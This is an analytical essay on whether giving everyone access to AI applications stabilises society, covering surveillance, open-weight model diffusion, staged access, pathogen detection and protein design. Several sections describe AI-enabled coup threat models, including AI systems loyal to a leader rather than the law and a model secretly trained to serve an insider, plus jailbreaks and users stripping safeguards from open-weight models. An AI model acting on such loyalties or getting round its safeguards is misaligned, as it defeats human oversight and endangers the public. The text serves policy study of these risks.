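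Brin compares an open society to a restaurant. Diners could listen to each other but mostly don't, because other people would notice and disapprove. If paper screens separated the tables, people could put an ear to the screen without anyone seeing them. The comparison works less well for cameras, because a person on the street, unlike a diner, can't see who is watching. A city could fix this by recording every search and telling people who had looked for them, but the police would have good reasons to exempt their own investigations. A related concern, from the blog Boing Boing (2008), is that nobody can be sure the powerful are disclosing everything.

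Giving access to a chosen few may be the best arrangement for camera footage of ordinary people, though neither writer says much about it. Detectives could search the footage with a judge's permission, defence lawyers could get any that might help their clients, and an independent inspector could check the record of searches.

| Who can use the cameras | Main benefit | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
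| Nobody | People can be anonymous in public | Some crimes go unsolved, and somebody may install cameras secretly |
| Only the police | Officers can find suspects quickly | Nobody outside the police can discover abuses |
| Police, judges, defence lawyers and inspectors | Outsiders can check what the police do | The people with access may protect each other |
| Everyone | Residents can watch the police | Stalkers and blackmailers can watch residents |

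Universal access looks better for pictures of officials at work, because it helps the public hold officials to account and is of little use to stalkers. "Surveillance" therefore covers at least two applications, and the test can give a different result for each.

### How AI capabilities spread

Brin's claim that nobody can keep cameras out is a version of the test's first premise, that useful capabilities spread. A reader's post on The Society Pages, a sociology site, looks back on Brin's book and questions the common assumption that because society has become more transparent, it will continue to do so until everything is visible. Events since 1998 partly support Brin, since most people now carry a camera, but cities have rarely let the public look through police cameras.

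AI capabilities spread mainly because training a model to a given standard gets cheaper as chips improve and researchers find methods that need less computing. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* gives the example of an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to 93% accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company said it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price.

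As costs fall, more people can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and the same budget buys a better model (the performance effect).

Suppose the cost of training a given model falls tenfold every two years, and a new capability first appears in a model that costs £100 million to train. A company with £10 million can train a similar model two years later, and a small group with £100,000 can do so after six. But if the first company spends another £100 million in year six, it gets a model that would have cost £100 billion at the start. So the small group gets the original capability, while the biggest spender stays well ahead.

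The value of this lead depends on the task. *Increased Compute Efficiency* describes performance ceilings, beyond which a better model is hardly more useful. Face recognition may be close to its ceiling, with error rates as low as 1 in 1,000. Once many people have software that good, the leader can't gain much from better software, but it can run more copies. For example, a government could search a million cameras while a resident searches ten. In direct contests such as financial trading, even a slight lead in quality can be very valuable because the fastest trader gets the profit.

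The calculation assumes that everyone keeps spending the same amount and learns about new methods at the same time. In practice, the largest companies have increased their spending faster than others and can keep their discoveries secret, which slows the spread. But a small group doesn't need to train a model if a company publishes the weights of one it has trained.

### Open-weight models in 2026

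Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, but people can use a closed model only through its developer. The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones is therefore a rough measure of how long the leading companies can keep a capability to themselves.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the research group's estimates of how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The estimate was about three months in October 2025 and an average of four months between January and May 2026. In October 2026 it was six to seven months for cybersecurity.

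The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 narrow cybersecurity tasks and found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. In AISI's 2025 tests, the gap had been six to ten months. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests and compared different models, so combining their figures into a trend would be a mistake.

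The real gaps may be larger than these estimates. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 sets of tests and found a gap of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, which may make it look better than it is. The gaps are also measured from the date a company releases its model, although the company may have been using it for months by then.

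A closed model's abilities seem to reach the public in less than a year, much faster than the five years that Buterin's rule of thumb allows for moving from a supercomputer to a laptop. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on an ordinary gaming computer matched the best models within a year.

Some of the abilities that spread are dangerous. In July and August 2026, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, published an evaluation of the open-weight model Kimi K3. It completed a simulated attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one might be harder to attack. But someone with a 10% chance of breaking into each of 20 similar networks has about an 88% chance of getting into at least one.

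Open-weight models are also harder to control after release. The Decoder reports AISI's finding that users can easily get round the models' safeguards because they can use the models without an intermediary. It also reports AISI's warning that the models' growing cyber abilities create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

The first premise therefore looks strong for abilities that depend mainly on a model, but weaker when an application also needs something few people have. Anyone may soon be able to download software that recognises every face in a city, but only the authorities will have the cameras, the passport photographs and the power to arrest people. Access to surveillance is exclusive unless a government deliberately opens its systems.

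### AI-enabled coups

If one group had a much more capable AI than anybody else, even a few months' lead could give it enough time to do lasting harm. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines this danger.

People who seize power have always needed soldiers to obey them and officials to keep the country running, and some may refuse. Suppose a president needs 50 commanders to take part in a coup, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all 50 obey is about 0.5%. If 50 copies of one AI system replace the commanders, either all of them obey or none do, so the chance that all obey could be 90%.

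Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier:

- A leader could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to the leader and not to the law.
- Someone inside an AI company could secretly train a model to serve them. Governments and armies might then use the model without knowing.
- A small group could have exclusive access to AI that is extremely good at hacking, planning or designing weapons.

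Wider access helps most with the third of these dangers. If parliament, the courts and rival companies have AI of similar quality, they are more likely to notice and resist a plot. Wider access helps much less against a robot army that obeys only the president, because people with a good chatbot still don't have robots. Addressing that danger requires rules about whom military AI obeys and checks that nobody has tampered with it.

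Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing the most capable systems with several independent groups, not with the whole public. This makes sense because the institutions that can stop a coup are few and easy to name. Under universal access, a colonel planning a coup would have the same AI as the courts. The report is a forecast about systems more capable than today's, but following its advice would take little effort and would be a sensible precaution even if a coup using AI is unlikely.

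### What rivals might do about a monopoly

Exclusive access by one country could also provoke an attack from outside. *Superintelligence Strategy* considers what would happen if one state tried to build AI far more capable than anyone else's in order to dominate the world. Its rivals would fear that it might succeed and leave them at its mercy, or that it might lose control of the AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that rivals would sabotage a state's attempt at an AI monopoly before it succeeded. They could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt the training, then attack the data centre's power and cooling, and finally bomb it. The state could build its data centre underground to protect it, but that might take three to five times as long, and rivals could interfere during construction. Because each side would know that others could wreck its project, nobody would try for a monopoly.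 The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

The historical evidence is mixed. According to the paper, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But it didn't attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Governments may threaten or plan sabotage more readily than they carry it out, especially against a country that can hit back.

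Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that powerful AI would give one country a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way on everything and keep that position indefinitely. That would require making nuclear retaliation tolerable, which is technically very demanding. They add that experts disagree widely about how likely a preventive war is, with *Superintelligence Strategy* near the high end of the range. But a rival that believes a monopoly is coming might attack even if it is mistaken.

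Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could reassure its rivals by showing that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. For example, a rival that rates being crushed as a loss of 100 and a preventive war as a loss of 40 would attack if it thought the chance of being crushed was above 40%. Suppose it sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get one if it is possible, and an 80% chance that the United States would then use it to crush the rival. The overall chance of being crushed is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 20%, so the rival waits.

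If the rival became certain that the United States was about to get a decisive advantage, the figure would rise to 80%. The United States would then have to persuade the rival to halve its estimate of American hostility. Reassurance therefore gets harder as people become more certain about what AI can do, which is also when it matters most.

A public promise may not be enough. Breaking one damages a country's reputation, but a government might accept that in exchange for permanent dominance, so even an aggressive one would make the promise and wait. Power might also change the president who made the promise, or a successor might want different things, as with Reagan's offer to share missile defences. Patell and Guest think it would help to make abuse difficult or impossible, for instance by designing hardware so that AI systems can't acquire certain capabilities. Many of the most convincing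 measures depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

Universal access would remove the fear of a monopoly, but it would also give the technology to terrorists. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore proposes that the great powers stay roughly level while keeping the most dangerous AI away from everybody else. It proposes letting protective dual-use technology spread widely, but restricting technology that could cause a catastrophe and is hard to defend against. Excluding terrorists would be safer than excluding a nuclear rival, because terrorists can't attack a data centre with hypersonic missiles.

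### When cheap weapons seem to require concentrated control

A stronger argument for excluding people starts from the possibility of a weapon that is cheap, devastating and impossible to stop. Good defences in most areas would not be enough, because one such weapon could destroy everything they protect. Threats can't deter millions of owners, so someone would have to prevent people from getting the weapon and be strong enough to enforce the ban on everyone.

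On this view, a few governments should take control of the most capable AI while it is still expensive to train, and let the public use only safe versions. If only five companies can train a dangerous model, a government can put inspectors in all five. But if training costs fall a thousandfold, it may have to watch thousands of small firms, and eventually private computers, which would make control more intrusive and less reliable.

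If such a weapon exists, much of this is hard to dispute. *Increased Compute Efficiency* also concludes that governments may need to be ready to restrict intolerably dangerous capabilities, perhaps by halting specific areas of research. But the argument supports control over the weapon, which doesn't require giving a few people control over all advanced AI. A government can restrict the sale of dangerous DNA without owning every model that can be used for biology, and it can require a licence for one kind of training without restricting other kinds.

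Access for everyone and access for a few are hardest to separate when it comes to enforcement. Open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed models, so a government that wanted to keep a capability exclusive for decades would have to watch others and stop them from building it. The surveillance that Bostrom describes in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" would itself be an exclusive application of AI. People who begin by restricting a weapon may end up with Brin's first city, where only the police can see what the cameras record.

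As in the earlier example, a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe from an uncontrolled weapon adds up to about 40% over 50 years. If one or a few people control the weapon instead, a 1% yearly chance that they seize permanent power adds up to the same amount. Concentrating access reduces the total danger only if that yearly chance is below 1%, or if their rule would be much less bad than the catastrophe.

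Some supporters of concentration argue that it would be less bad because AI might make a country so rich that even selfish rulers could give everybody a comfortable life for a tiny share of their wealth, and only a few rulers would have to be willing. This is possible, but people would depend on the goodwill of rulers they couldn't remove. Comfort also wouldn't protect anyone the rulers regarded as an enemy.

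Nobody knows how large the risks of open access and concentrated control are, and both will differ between weapons. The value of open access would be easy to exaggerate for a disease that could kill billions. But most cyber tools can do only limited damage, and concentrating control of them would do more harm than it prevented.

### Staged access and the problem of choosing defenders

Staged access is meant to avoid both extremes. Chosen users, usually defenders, get an application before everyone else, and the developer widens access as defences improve.

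Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argue for this approach in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, mainly because a developer can always release a model's weights later but can never take them back. Once the weights are released, users can remove the safeguards, train the model to do new and harmful things, and ignore any corrected version. Seger and colleagues accept that openness has usually made software safer, because outsiders find and repair flaws. They expect the most capable AI models to be different, because flaws in a model take longer to find and often have no simple repair.

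A rough calculation shows the value of being able to wait. Suppose releasing a model would bring benefits worth 20, but has a 10% chance of also causing harm worth 300. Releasing it immediately is worth 20 − 30 = −10 on average. If the developer waits six months, the benefits fall to 18, but testing shows whether the model is dangerous. The developer then releases it only if it is safe, which is 90% likely, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 18, or about 16, on average.

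The calculation depends on nobody else releasing a similar model in the meantime. If defenders need 12 months to prepare and an open-weight model catches up in six, staged access gives them half the time they need. A company can't extend the period by keeping its own model closed for longer. The shorter lead is still valuable if defenders use it, but the slow repairs after Project Glasswing suggest that many won't manage to.

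Even with more time, staged access requires someone to choose the defenders, which gives that person power over everyone left out. A large bank is an obvious choice for a tool that finds software flaws, but a spy agency is less so, because it both protects its own country's computers and breaks into other countries'. If an American company includes the American agency and excludes the Chinese one, China will reasonably see the programme as exclusive access for its rival. Small hospitals, volunteer programmers and poor countries may be left out because nobody thought of them.

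Giving more people access makes the choice of who gets it fairer, but makes the model harder to keep from criminals. If each organisation has a 1% chance a year of letting a criminal in, the chance of at least one such failure in a year is about 40% with 50 organisations and over 99% with 500. The developer can limit the damage by keeping the weights on its own computers and answering users' requests from there. It can then watch for misuse and cut off a criminal who gets in, but it can also see what the defenders are working on and cut them off too.

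Seger and colleagues take this worry about concentrated control seriously, because spreading control is one of the main arguments for open release. They suggest giving the public more say over how companies develop and release AI, and want governments to oversee the riskiest decisions. This would help where the government is accountable, but elsewhere government oversight may just add the government to the few who already have control.

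A developer could reduce its discretion by publishing the conditions for joining, letting rejected applicants appeal to someone independent, and setting a date by which access will widen unless there is new evidence of danger. The date matters because those already in a programme benefit from keeping others out. For example, a security company that has the best flaw-finding AI to itself can charge more for its services.

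### When stability protects a bad order

Even if everyone has access to an application that makes attacks harder, the result may be bad, because the application may protect a bad status quo. *Beyond Defensive Technology* defines defensive technologies broadly, as those that preserve the status quo by preventing unwanted changes, giving warning of them or helping people recover afterwards. Examples include fire sprinklers and encryption.

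The essay's best example is AI safety research on jailbreaks, which are inputs that trick an AI model into ignoring its rules. Researchers try to make models resist jailbreaks because a terrorist might use one to get help with a weapon. But a dictator could install AI on every computer in the country to monitor what people do and delete forbidden opinions. People who wanted to organise a revolt would then need to fool the AI, and the same research would make that harder.

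Even if everyone has access to research on protecting AI systems, it can help the dictator more than the dictator's subjects. The subjects could use it to protect their own AI systems, but they don't have a national surveillance network to protect. Equal access to a technique can still help the side that already has more power, which is a version of Schneier's objection to Brin.

The example also shows that "stabilising" is ambiguous. Resistance to tampering makes it harder for people to attack institutions, which counts as stabilising. But a dictatorship is an institution that overwhelms its own people, and protecting it helps it do so. Someone who counts only attacks on the government will be too quick to judge the application stabilising.

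The harm can last a long time. If a dictatorship has a 30% chance of falling in each decade, it will last about 33 years on average. If better surveillance and protection cut that chance to 5%, the average rises to about 200 years. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian regime unshakable. Defences against fire don't carry this risk, because nobody wants a fire to spread.

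*Beyond Defensive Technology* still concludes that most defensive technologies do more good than harm, because people agree about a lot. Hardly anyone wants epidemics, house fires or hospital computers that criminals can shut down. The essay also suggests that releasing a technology can be worthwhile even if bad people will use it, for example if it protects many people and helps oppress relatively few, or if it keeps something more dangerous out of a bad government's hands.

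Withholding a defence may also achieve little. A dictator can pay for research on jailbreaks, and can probably download a fairly resistant model within a year of its release, while hospitals and schools elsewhere would go without the protection. This argument is weaker for technology built for mass surveillance, because refusing to sell it could significantly delay a dictator and few innocent people would miss it.

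A comment on the essay distinguishes protecting people from preserving the existing order. Some technologies upset that order without making attacks easier. Crespo's MP3 player, for example, made it harder for a detective to lie but gave nobody a way to hurt him. Encrypted messaging can also upset the existing order in a dictatorship. It protects the secret police as well as the people, but the police already had secure ways to talk to each other, so the people gain more.

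## Applying the test step by step

Two careful assessors could agree on every fact about encrypted messaging in a dictatorship and still disagree about whether it is stabilising. They would find out why sooner if each wrote down whose security they meant before giving an answer. A fixed procedure makes people do this:

1. Name the application and the people who would use it, including the worst of them.
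2. Name what should stay stable.
3. Choose the alternative to compare universal access with.
4. Judge the transition and the end state separately.
5. Write down what evidence would reverse the answer.

Software that copies a person's voice from a short recording is a simple case. "Voice AI" would be too broad a name, because it also covers dictation software. The users include people about to lose their voices to illness and fraudsters who phone a bank pretending to be a customer. Someone who wants to keep telephone banking stable will ask how banks identify callers, while someone who cares more about families will ask how a grandmother can tell whether it is really her grandson asking for money. Banks can switch to another identity check more easily than she can.

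Voice-copying software is already easy to get, so the realistic alternative to releasing a new version is a world that still has the existing ones. An assessor who compares the release with a world without any such software will blame the new version for fraud that would happen anyway.

The transition can decide the result even when the end state is good. Suppose the software brings benefits worth £40 million a year. Fraud costs £100 million a year until banks stop trusting voices, and £10 million a year afterwards. If banks take three years to change, the benefits over ten years are £400 million and the fraud costs £370 million. If they take four years, the fraud costs £460 million, and the software does more harm than good over the decade, even though the end state is the same.

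An assessor can also use these figures to set a condition for the last step: if most banks still accept a voice as proof of identity after three years, a favourable answer was probably wrong. Such a condition is best set early, because people become attached to their first impression. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, reports that well-informed people tell him a technology is "obviously" defensive, while others tell him it is obviously offensive. He recommends regular re-evaluation by independent people with different backgrounds.

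### Six criteria

The harm that one user can do matters most, because it determines whether rare misuse is tolerable. If 100 out of a million users each steal £1,000, the total loss is £100,000, which a banking system can absorb. If each of those 100 people could instead start an epidemic, good answers to the other questions would hardly matter.

Defence also needs to be as cheap and as fast as attack. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* argues that attackers often have a natural advantage with AI, since they can exploit an existing weakness without much planning. Defenders have to coordinate, protect many systems and keep adapting. There are exceptions, such as software whose owner checks it before release. Speed needs separate attention because a cheap defence is no use if it arrives after the attack.

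Some defences work only if the potential victims do something. An email company can filter out fraudulent messages for all its customers at once, but a training course protects only the people who take it and remember it. If 90% of a million people follow good advice, 100,000 are still exposed, and they probably include many of those least able to cope with a loss. *Considerations* notes that people with little technical knowledge, a poor internet connection or a language barrier may be unable to use AI to defend themselves.

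An application that rewards moving first is dangerous even if none of its users is malicious. The submarine tracker is the clearest example, because it gives a frightened government a reason to attack first.

Learning about an application by trial and error is safer when people can reverse the damage, as when a bank refunds stolen money. But nobody can make a leaked medical record secret again, and even one irreversible mistake like that may be unacceptable.

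The remaining criterion is whether the underlying capability transfers to harmful uses. *Considerations* covers much of this under "adaptability", which includes how easily people can modify a system or move what it has learned into another one. Its example is GPT-J, an open language model small enough to run in many places, which led to WormGPT, a model made for cybercriminals. An application that looks harmless as sold can still fail this criterion if buyers can access the underlying model.

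The test should start with the harm one user can do, then use the other criteria to judge whether people could live with that harm. Counting how many criteria an application meets would be a mistake, because it could do well on five and still be intolerable if one user could kill millions with it.

### Comparison with two published frameworks

*Considerations* lists six factors of its own:

- what a system can do, both in breadth and in depth;
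- who can use it, and how;
- how easily people can adapt it;
- how it spreads and how its developer releases it;
- what safeguards it has;
- the political and legal setting.

The universal-access test assumes that everyone who wants the application has it, which settles the second and fourth of these factors. Under that assumption, many safeguards are also unreliable, because determined users can choose a version without them. These factors become useful again when an application has failed the test and someone has to decide how to respond. *Considerations* describes access as a possible bottleneck, since tight control can limit what people do even with a very capable system.

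The paper does not catalogue applications because their uses change and depend on context. But it notes that the same AI system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another, which is a good reason to judge each application separately.

The paper's worked example is disinformation. A model with broad knowledge can write false stories on many subjects and can also help detect them. People can retrain an open model to remove its filters, or to recognise the latest kind of propaganda. Listing these factors identifies effects in both directions but does not measure which is larger, and the paper calls for measurable indicators as future work. The criteria above have the same weakness where nobody has data, though assessors can measure some of them, such as how many days a repair takes.

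The political setting is a useful addition to the criteria. *Considerations* notes that tension between countries makes people more likely to use AI for attacks, and that weak regulation lets them do so with little risk. The same forged video of a president might cause a day's confusion in one country and a riot in another. An assessor should therefore say where an application would be stabilising, as well as for whom.

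*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the test, because it takes as given which AI capabilities exist and how far they have spread, and considers how society can reduce the harm. It describes five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has a wider impact. Controls on AI models act on the first two stages, while adaptation acts on the other three through what the paper calls avoidance, defence and remedy.

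In one example, a criminal sends personalised emails to trick a weapons company's staff into giving away access to its files. The company can make staff names and addresses harder to find (avoidance). It can warn staff about suspicious emails and let fewer people open sensitive files (defence). It can also keep false documents on its computers, so a thief can't be sure which stolen designs are real (remedy).

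Suppose there would otherwise be 1,000 dangerous emails. Hiding addresses cuts that to 500, and warnings and tighter access stop 90% of those. False documents make half of the remaining 50 thefts worthless, which leaves 25 that do serious damage. None of the three measures has to be perfect, as long as they don't all fail against the same clever criminal.

This framework makes the fourth step of the procedure more exact. Someone who expects a good end state because "society will adapt" should be able to say what the avoidance, defence or remedy is, who will pay for it and how long it will take. Bernardi and colleagues mention one drastic remedy, rerunning elections, which Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all done, but the researchers would consider it only in extreme cases of manipulation by AI.

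Bernardi and colleagues also explain why adaptation may not happen. People may not know about the risk, institutions may lack the money or skill to respond, and countries may fail to coordinate. Britain took decades to act on the dangers of smoking, even though the cause of harm was far simpler than it usually is with AI. They therefore recommend a repeating cycle in which people identify risks, choose responses, carry them out and measure whether they work. They call a society's ability to do this its resilience.

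### AI that detects new pathogens

Most tests for infection look for a particular virus or bacterium. They are sensitive, but *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering* (Matus and Harrison, 2026) points out that such a test "only answers the question you thought to ask". Metagenomic sequencing instead reads the genetic material of everything in a sample, so scientists don't have to choose a pathogen in advance. Cooke's *Preparing for the unknown* argues that this matters because nobody has described most of the many millions of virus species.

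The application is an AI system that searches this genetic data for pathogens that are new or spreading unusually fast. Its users would be hospitals, health agencies and universities, along with foreign governments and anyone planning a biological attack. The main thing to keep stable is health services' ability to contain an outbreak.

The realistic alternative is later detection, since many places already test sewage. In *Scaling wastewater surveillance for global biosecurity*, Barron counts dozens of countries with such programmes. The UK Health Security Agency's network covers about 25 million people in England, according to its *Sewage detectives* (2026). The network tests for a list of common viruses, and the agency is also trying a method that needs no list. Swiss scientists already look for flu, Covid-19 and the respiratory virus RSV, and want to flag unknown threats as well, according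 to Euronews' *How sifting through sewage could help scientists spot the next pandemic* (2026).

Much of the AI has not been built yet. Хусаинов (2026) reports in *Анализ сточных вод и искусственный интеллект помогут раньше выявлять вспышки инфекций* that Scripps Research in the United States received $2 million in grants for sewage monitoring, partly to build AI that combines different kinds of data to forecast outbreaks.

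Earlier detection can be very valuable because infections multiply. If the number of infected people doubles every three days, a system that detects an outbreak at 100 cases gives a city about ten more days than one that detects it at 1,000. The city might use that time to warn doctors and trace contacts while there are still few enough to trace.

False alarms are likely to be the biggest problem during the transition. If a country tests 500 samples a day and one in 1,000 gives a false alarm, it will get about 180 a year. Officials who have investigated 50 of them may be slow to investigate the next. A second, independent test that wrongly confirms only one in 100 of these would reduce the number to about two a year. UKHSA plans to compare its results with those of other technologies before using them more widely, because different pathogens behave differently in sewage. Detection is also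 useful only if someone acts on it, and UKHSA says that a key aim is to close the gap between data and action.

With detectors everywhere, outbreaks would be harder to miss and an attacker would be less likely to go unnoticed. A single person misusing a detector could do little direct harm. People would gain some protection without having to do anything, because sewage tests cover even those who never see a doctor. An attacker could study the detector for gaps, but a health agency can keep its sampling sites and alarm thresholds private, and hospitals would still notice very sick patients. The application passes the test fairly clearly.

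The answer should change if officials begin to ignore the alarms, or if governments start using the system to watch people rather than diseases.

Two careful assessors might disagree about that second possibility. Sewage also contains traces of drugs and other chemicals, and Biobot, the company Matus and Harrison write for, already monitors opioids. One assessor might say that sewage surveillance helps doctors and threatens nobody, because a sample from a city of a million people can't identify anyone. The other might reply that a sample from a hostel with 50 residents could lead the police there. UKHSA intends to explore testing at individual hospitals and transport hubs, so samples won't always come from whole cities.

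The procedure settles part of this dispute. The application named in the first step reads genetic sequences, and testing the same sewage for drugs is a different application. But sequencing everything in a sample can also pick up human DNA, so the second assessor's concern is still partly valid. Both assessors would probably accept a rule that programmes must discard human sequences and get special permission to sample fewer than, say, 5,000 people.

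### AI that designs proteins

Proteins are chains of molecules called amino acids, and these chains fold into shapes. Many medicines work by attaching to a particular protein in the body, so a scientist who can design a protein that attaches to a chosen target has begun developing a possible drug.

In November 2026 OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 models could design proteins using reasoning and ordinary computer code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports laboratory evidence of binding to all five targets in the main experiment. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 proposed shapes for very small proteins, and that a laboratory company, Onava, made and tested 322 of the designs. Of these, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets.

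If every target were equally easy, a laboratory that tested 20 designs would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one that worked. But 18 of the 35 successes were for a single target, and another target had only one.

Specialised tools still did much of the design work. One program selected the amino acids for the shapes GPT-6.2 proposed, and two others selected which designs to make. OpenAI's best internal model was also poor at predicting a protein's whole structure from its amino acids, scoring 0.38 out of 1 compared with 0.93 for a specialised program. OpenAI published no data on whether the proteins were potent or toxic.

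The application is an AI system that turns a scientist's description of a target into a protein design. Its users would include drug companies, university laboratories, small groups that can't afford a protein specialist, and possibly somebody who wants to make a toxin. The things to keep stable are the public's safety from deliberate poisoning or disease and doctors' ability to respond.

Choosing the alternative is harder than it was for pathogen detection. Scientists already have RFdiffusion, a specialised design program that anyone can download. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) compares GPT-6.2's success rate of 10.9% with the 19% in RFdiffusion's original paper. The experiments differed, so the comparison is rough, but GPT-6.2 clearly didn't make a new kind of protein design possible. It may have made protein design easier. Faisal reports that researchers could say in plain language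 where a protein should attach and how many coils it should have.

Suppose 10,000 people can use the specialised programs well, and plain-language design raises that to a million. An assessor who compares only success rates will see no increase in danger, because that comparison leaves out the hundredfold increase in users. Most of the new users would still lack a laboratory and the skill to use it, but some could pay a company to make and test their designs, as OpenAI did.

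The transition could favour attackers because trials to show that a medicine is safe and effective usually take years, while someone making a poison needs no trials or approval. The end state depends on whether companies that make DNA to order learn to recognise dangerous designs they have never seen, and on whether AI also makes treatments faster to develop.

Two assessors could reach different answers here from the same evidence. One might point out that a protein can't reproduce, so each batch can harm only the people it reaches, which makes it much less dangerous than a contagious virus, and that most of the benefits go to patients. This assessor would probably pass the application if DNA suppliers check their orders.

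Someone might object that viruses are partly made of proteins, so an AI system that designs proteins well could eventually help somebody alter a virus. This concern is reasonable, and developers test for it. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a life sciences model, lists evaluations involving virus proteins. If the application includes work on virus proteins, one user could do far more harm, and universal access would probably be destabilising.

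The disagreement is therefore mostly about the first step. A tool that designs only small binding proteins and refuses work on viruses is a different application from one that designs whatever its user asks for. The narrower tool has a reasonable chance of passing. The broader one should fail unless defences become much better, because someone could use it to design a contagious weapon, and even one such misuse would be intolerable.

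| Criterion | Detecting pathogens | Designing any protein |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm one user can do | Small, apart from abuses of privacy | Possibly very large, if the work extends to viruses |
| Cost and speed of defence | Sewage tests cover many people cheaply | New treatments take much longer than a new design |
| What victims must do | Nothing, though officials must respond | Get treatment, if there is one |
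| Reward for moving first | Little | Little for most users |
| Reversing the damage | Officials can withdraw a false alarm | Nobody can reverse deaths |
| Transfer to harmful uses | Limited | Considerable |

New evidence could change the answer in the second column. The answer would be more favourable if DNA suppliers showed in realistic trials that they can catch harmful designs unlike anything on their lists. Proof that untrained people could turn a plain-language request into a working protein would make it less favourable, especially if automated laboratories did the practical work for them.

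### One model, many applications

A developer can approve of pathogen detection but not virus design, and may have one model that does both. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests of an OpenAI model with the company's biological filters switched off. The model was very good at carrying out protein-design work. On three of SecureBio's four sets of questions about biological knowledge relevant to misuse, it also scored higher than any model SecureBio had tested before.

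The problem extends across fields. OpenAI says its later Astra model can use scientific software and help researchers decide what to investigate next. It also says Astra reaches the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's own safety framework. Without safeguards, Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A biologist given an unrestricted copy would therefore also have a very capable hacking tool.

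This objection rules out one way of using the test, which is to count a model's good and bad applications and conclude that its weights are safe to publish if there are more good ones. A model with a hundred stabilising uses is still destabilising if it also lets anybody start a pandemic.

Judging applications separately can still be useful. Suppose a model has nine useful applications, each worth 10, and one harmful application that would do 200 of damage. Publishing the weights gives a net value of 90 − 200 = −110. If the developer keeps the model on its own computers and uses a filter that blocks 90% of the harmful use and 5% of the useful use, the net value is 85.5 − 20 = 65.5. If the filter blocks only half of the harmful use, the net value is −14.5, and the developer should keep the harmful capability from most users in some other way, or not release the model.

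To build this filter, the developer needs to know which application is harmful. OpenAI's addendum for GPT-Rosalind-6 lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards, alongside protections specific to biology and chemistry. Trust-based access can let a cancer laboratory do things that a stranger can't. In some cases the developer can also separate an application from the model completely. For example, a hospital's pathogen detector only has to read sequences and raise alarms, so it can be a small program that doesn't answer questions.

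Filtering and limiting access to trusted users no longer help once a similar model is available with open weights. The answer then depends on the adaptation that Bernardi and colleagues describe. They add that blocking a whole subject has drawbacks, because a model that does not discuss virology cannot help students and scientists trying to fight disease.

### Judging a technology before anyone uses it

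In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma that seems to apply to the test. When a technology is new, people can still change it easily, but they don't know what it will do. By the time they know, many others depend on it and changing it is expensive. People who apply the test early are therefore likely to get a wrong answer, but if they wait until the effects are known, the answer is likely to be useless.

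AI may make the dilemma worse. OpenAI tests whether its models can invent new methods in computational biology. One reason, according to company documents quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), is that scientific creativity could open dangerous lines of research "that are hard to anticipate". If the developer can't foresee what a model will discover, an outside assessor probably can't either.

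Nielsen acknowledges the temptation to give up on long-range foresight and respond to problems as they become imminent. He also gives an example where that approach works. Three of the first commercial jet airliners, de Havilland's Comets, crashed in their first year. The Comet never really recovered, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Passengers could see the danger and refuse to fly, so companies had a strong reason to remove it. Nielsen calls this a safety loop.

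Trial and error works badly when the harm falls on somebody other than the customer, takes years to appear or is hard to measure. A person who buys a protein-design service doesn't bear the risk that another customer will misuse it. A first disaster can also be too large to learn from. Foresight is most needed in these cases, and even a rough forecast may be better than none.

The forecast doesn't have to cover everything. Nobody could list every use of a new biological model, but a biologist can say before its release that a protein doesn't reproduce and a virus does. It is often clear early whether damage is reversible, too. Guesses about how institutions will respond are much less reliable, so an assessor should give them less weight.

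Assessors can also collect information as they go. Bernardi and colleagues suggest gathering it before development, for example from reports of large training runs, then testing models before release, and afterwards recording how people use them and what goes wrong. At each stage, assessors can correct their answer while changing course is still fairly easy. This is another reason to prefer decisions that people can undo, such as offering a filtered service instead of publishing the weights.

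### Whether anyone can sort technologies at all

Beyond his doubts about prediction, Nielsen thinks people may disagree about what counts as protective even when they know how a technology works. He discusses vaccines, missile shields and nuclear forces that can survive an attack, as well as two other cases that are difficult in different ways.

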